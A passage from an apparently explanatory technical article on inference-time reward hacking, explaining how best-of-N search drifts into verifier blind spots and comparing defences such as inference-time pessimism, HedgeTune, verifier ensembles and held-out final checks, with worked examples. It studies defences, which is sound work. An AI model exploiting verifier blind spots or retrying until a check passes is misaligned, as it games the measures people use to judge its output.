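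Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a different rule, *inference-time pessimism*. It penalizes the chi-squared divergence from the generator, which grows with the square of how much more likely an output becomes. If π₀(y) is the generator's probability of writing y, and γ/2 is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

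$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\gamma}\right),$$

with the cutoff λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Outputs below the cutoff never appear. Above it, an output's advantage grows in a straight line with its score, whereas under softened best-of-N it grows exponentially. If scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the cutoff is 0.5, the top output becomes four times as likely.

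The method approximates this distribution by rejection sampling, which draws candidates from the generator and accepts some of them at random. Drawing more samples brings the output closer to this fixed distribution instead of selecting for ever higher scores. Huang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method makes the best possible use of an imperfect reward model. In their experiments, best-of-N got worse as N grew, but inference-time pessimism did not. The strength of the penalty still has to be chosen, and the right strength depends on how wrong the verifier is.

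### Tuning the amount of selection

A simpler defence is to find the point where more selection starts to hurt, and stop there. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. Let u be an output's percentile by verifier score, from 0 to 1, and q(u) the average true quality at that percentile. For best-of-N, the peak in true quality satisfies

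$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0,$$

because the left side is the rate at which average quality changes with N. HedgeTune solves a similar equation for softened best-of-N. It needs a sample of outputs with both verifier scores and true-quality scores, for example from a judge too slow to use in the search itself.

This example compares all three rules at equal score. Suppose true quality equals the percentile u for the lowest 95% of outputs, then falls linearly from 0.95 to 0 over the top 5%, which is the blind spot. The middle three rows of the table use each rule's best setting, and the softened and pessimistic rules have as many samples as they need.

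| Rule | Average score percentile | Share from the blind spot | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0.50 | 5% | 0.48 |
| Best-of-6 | 0.86 | 26% | 0.72 |
| Softened, β = 7 | 0.86 | 30% | 0.70 |
| Pessimism, cutoff at 0.65 | 0.88 | 27% | 0.75 |
| Best-of-50 | 0.98 | 92% | 0.34 |

Pessimism is slightly more robust here, since it returns better outputs at a slightly higher score. Softening is slightly worse than drawing six samples, which takes much less work. But nearly all of the protection comes from optimizing less, since the three tuned rules differ by only 0.05 in output quality, while going from 6 samples to 50 lowers it by 0.38.

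Khalaf and colleagues built a similar blind spot into the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more samples, tuned softening gave 10% more true reward than best-of-N with the same number of samples. N was not tuned for best-of-N, so this does not show that softening beats drawing fewer samples. In a second test, which used small reward models trained on noisy preference labels, tuning either N or β avoided the decline.

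They also overstate a theorem, claiming that average true quality changes direction at most once as N grows for any bounded measure of quality. This holds if quality rises and then falls just once as the score increases, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose quality is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Average quality is then 0.61 with 3 samples, 0.05 with 50 and 0.99 with 5,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. In such cases, a tuning method that looks for a single turning point may settle on the wrong one.

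### Combining several verifiers

A search can also average several verifiers, so that their random errors partly cancel. If each has error variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of k of them has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Four verifiers cut the variance to a quarter if their errors are independent, but only to 63% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of verifiers can bring the variance below half.

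Ma et al. and Jin et al. averaged ranks instead of scores because their verifiers used different scales. Averaging ranks also limits how much an image can gain by fooling one verifier. Suppose three verifiers rank 96 images, and an image that exploits one verifier's blind spot ranks first with that verifier and 48th with the other two. Its average rank is 32, so it loses to a good image that ranks 20th with all three. If two of the verifiers share the blind spot and both rank the exploit first, its average rank is 17 and it wins.

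The ensemble of three image verifiers gave the best grade on the 200 general prompts, 88.2 compared with 87.1 for ImageReward alone. On prompts that test whether an image has the right colours, shapes and numbers of objects, ImageReward alone did better than the ensemble in all six categories. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic predictor, which scores images without using the prompt. A verifier that measures the wrong thing can make an ensemble worse even if its errors are independent of the other verifiers' errors.

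In the speech experiments, when the search optimized only speaker similarity or only pleasant sound, going beyond about 8 to 16 candidates did little to improve how accurately software could transcribe the speech, and sometimes made it less accurate. The ensemble avoided this, but it included the transcription check, so that result is weak evidence about errors outside the ensemble. Distance from the original recording is better evidence. With random search, the ensemble had the lowest distance or tied for it in five of six settings, though by small margins.

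Ensembles of language reward models also "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and others that Khalaf and colleagues cite.

### Keeping one verifier out of the search

A second verifier is harder to exploit if it only chooses among the finalists and doesn't guide the search. By the factor-N bound, when it chooses among ten finalists, its choice is at most ten times as likely to be an exploit as a finalist picked at random. This limit is far lower than the one for a verifier that guides every step.

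Such a check helps less the more it shares the first verifier's blind spots. Suppose half of the finalists are exploits, and the final check passes every good output. If it also passes 5% of the exploits, about 5% of the outputs it passes are exploits. If it passes 60%, about 38% are.

Some exploits, like those Bukharin and colleagues found, fool only one verifier, while others fool several. A verifier's usual error rate may not reveal which kind a search has found. The safest estimate comes from having people judge a sample of the search's own finalists, or from checking the sample against an answer key.

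The final check also loses its independence if the search keeps going back to it. Suppose the check passes 5% of exploits and each rejection leads to another attempt. A search that produces only exploits then has a 64% chance of getting one through in 20 attempts, even if it learns nothing from the rejections. If it does learn from them, the chance is higher. The Ladder limits how much a search can learn from the check by reporting only clear improvements. An exploit detector inside an evolutionary search is more exposed than a final check, because its verdicts determine which programs become parents.
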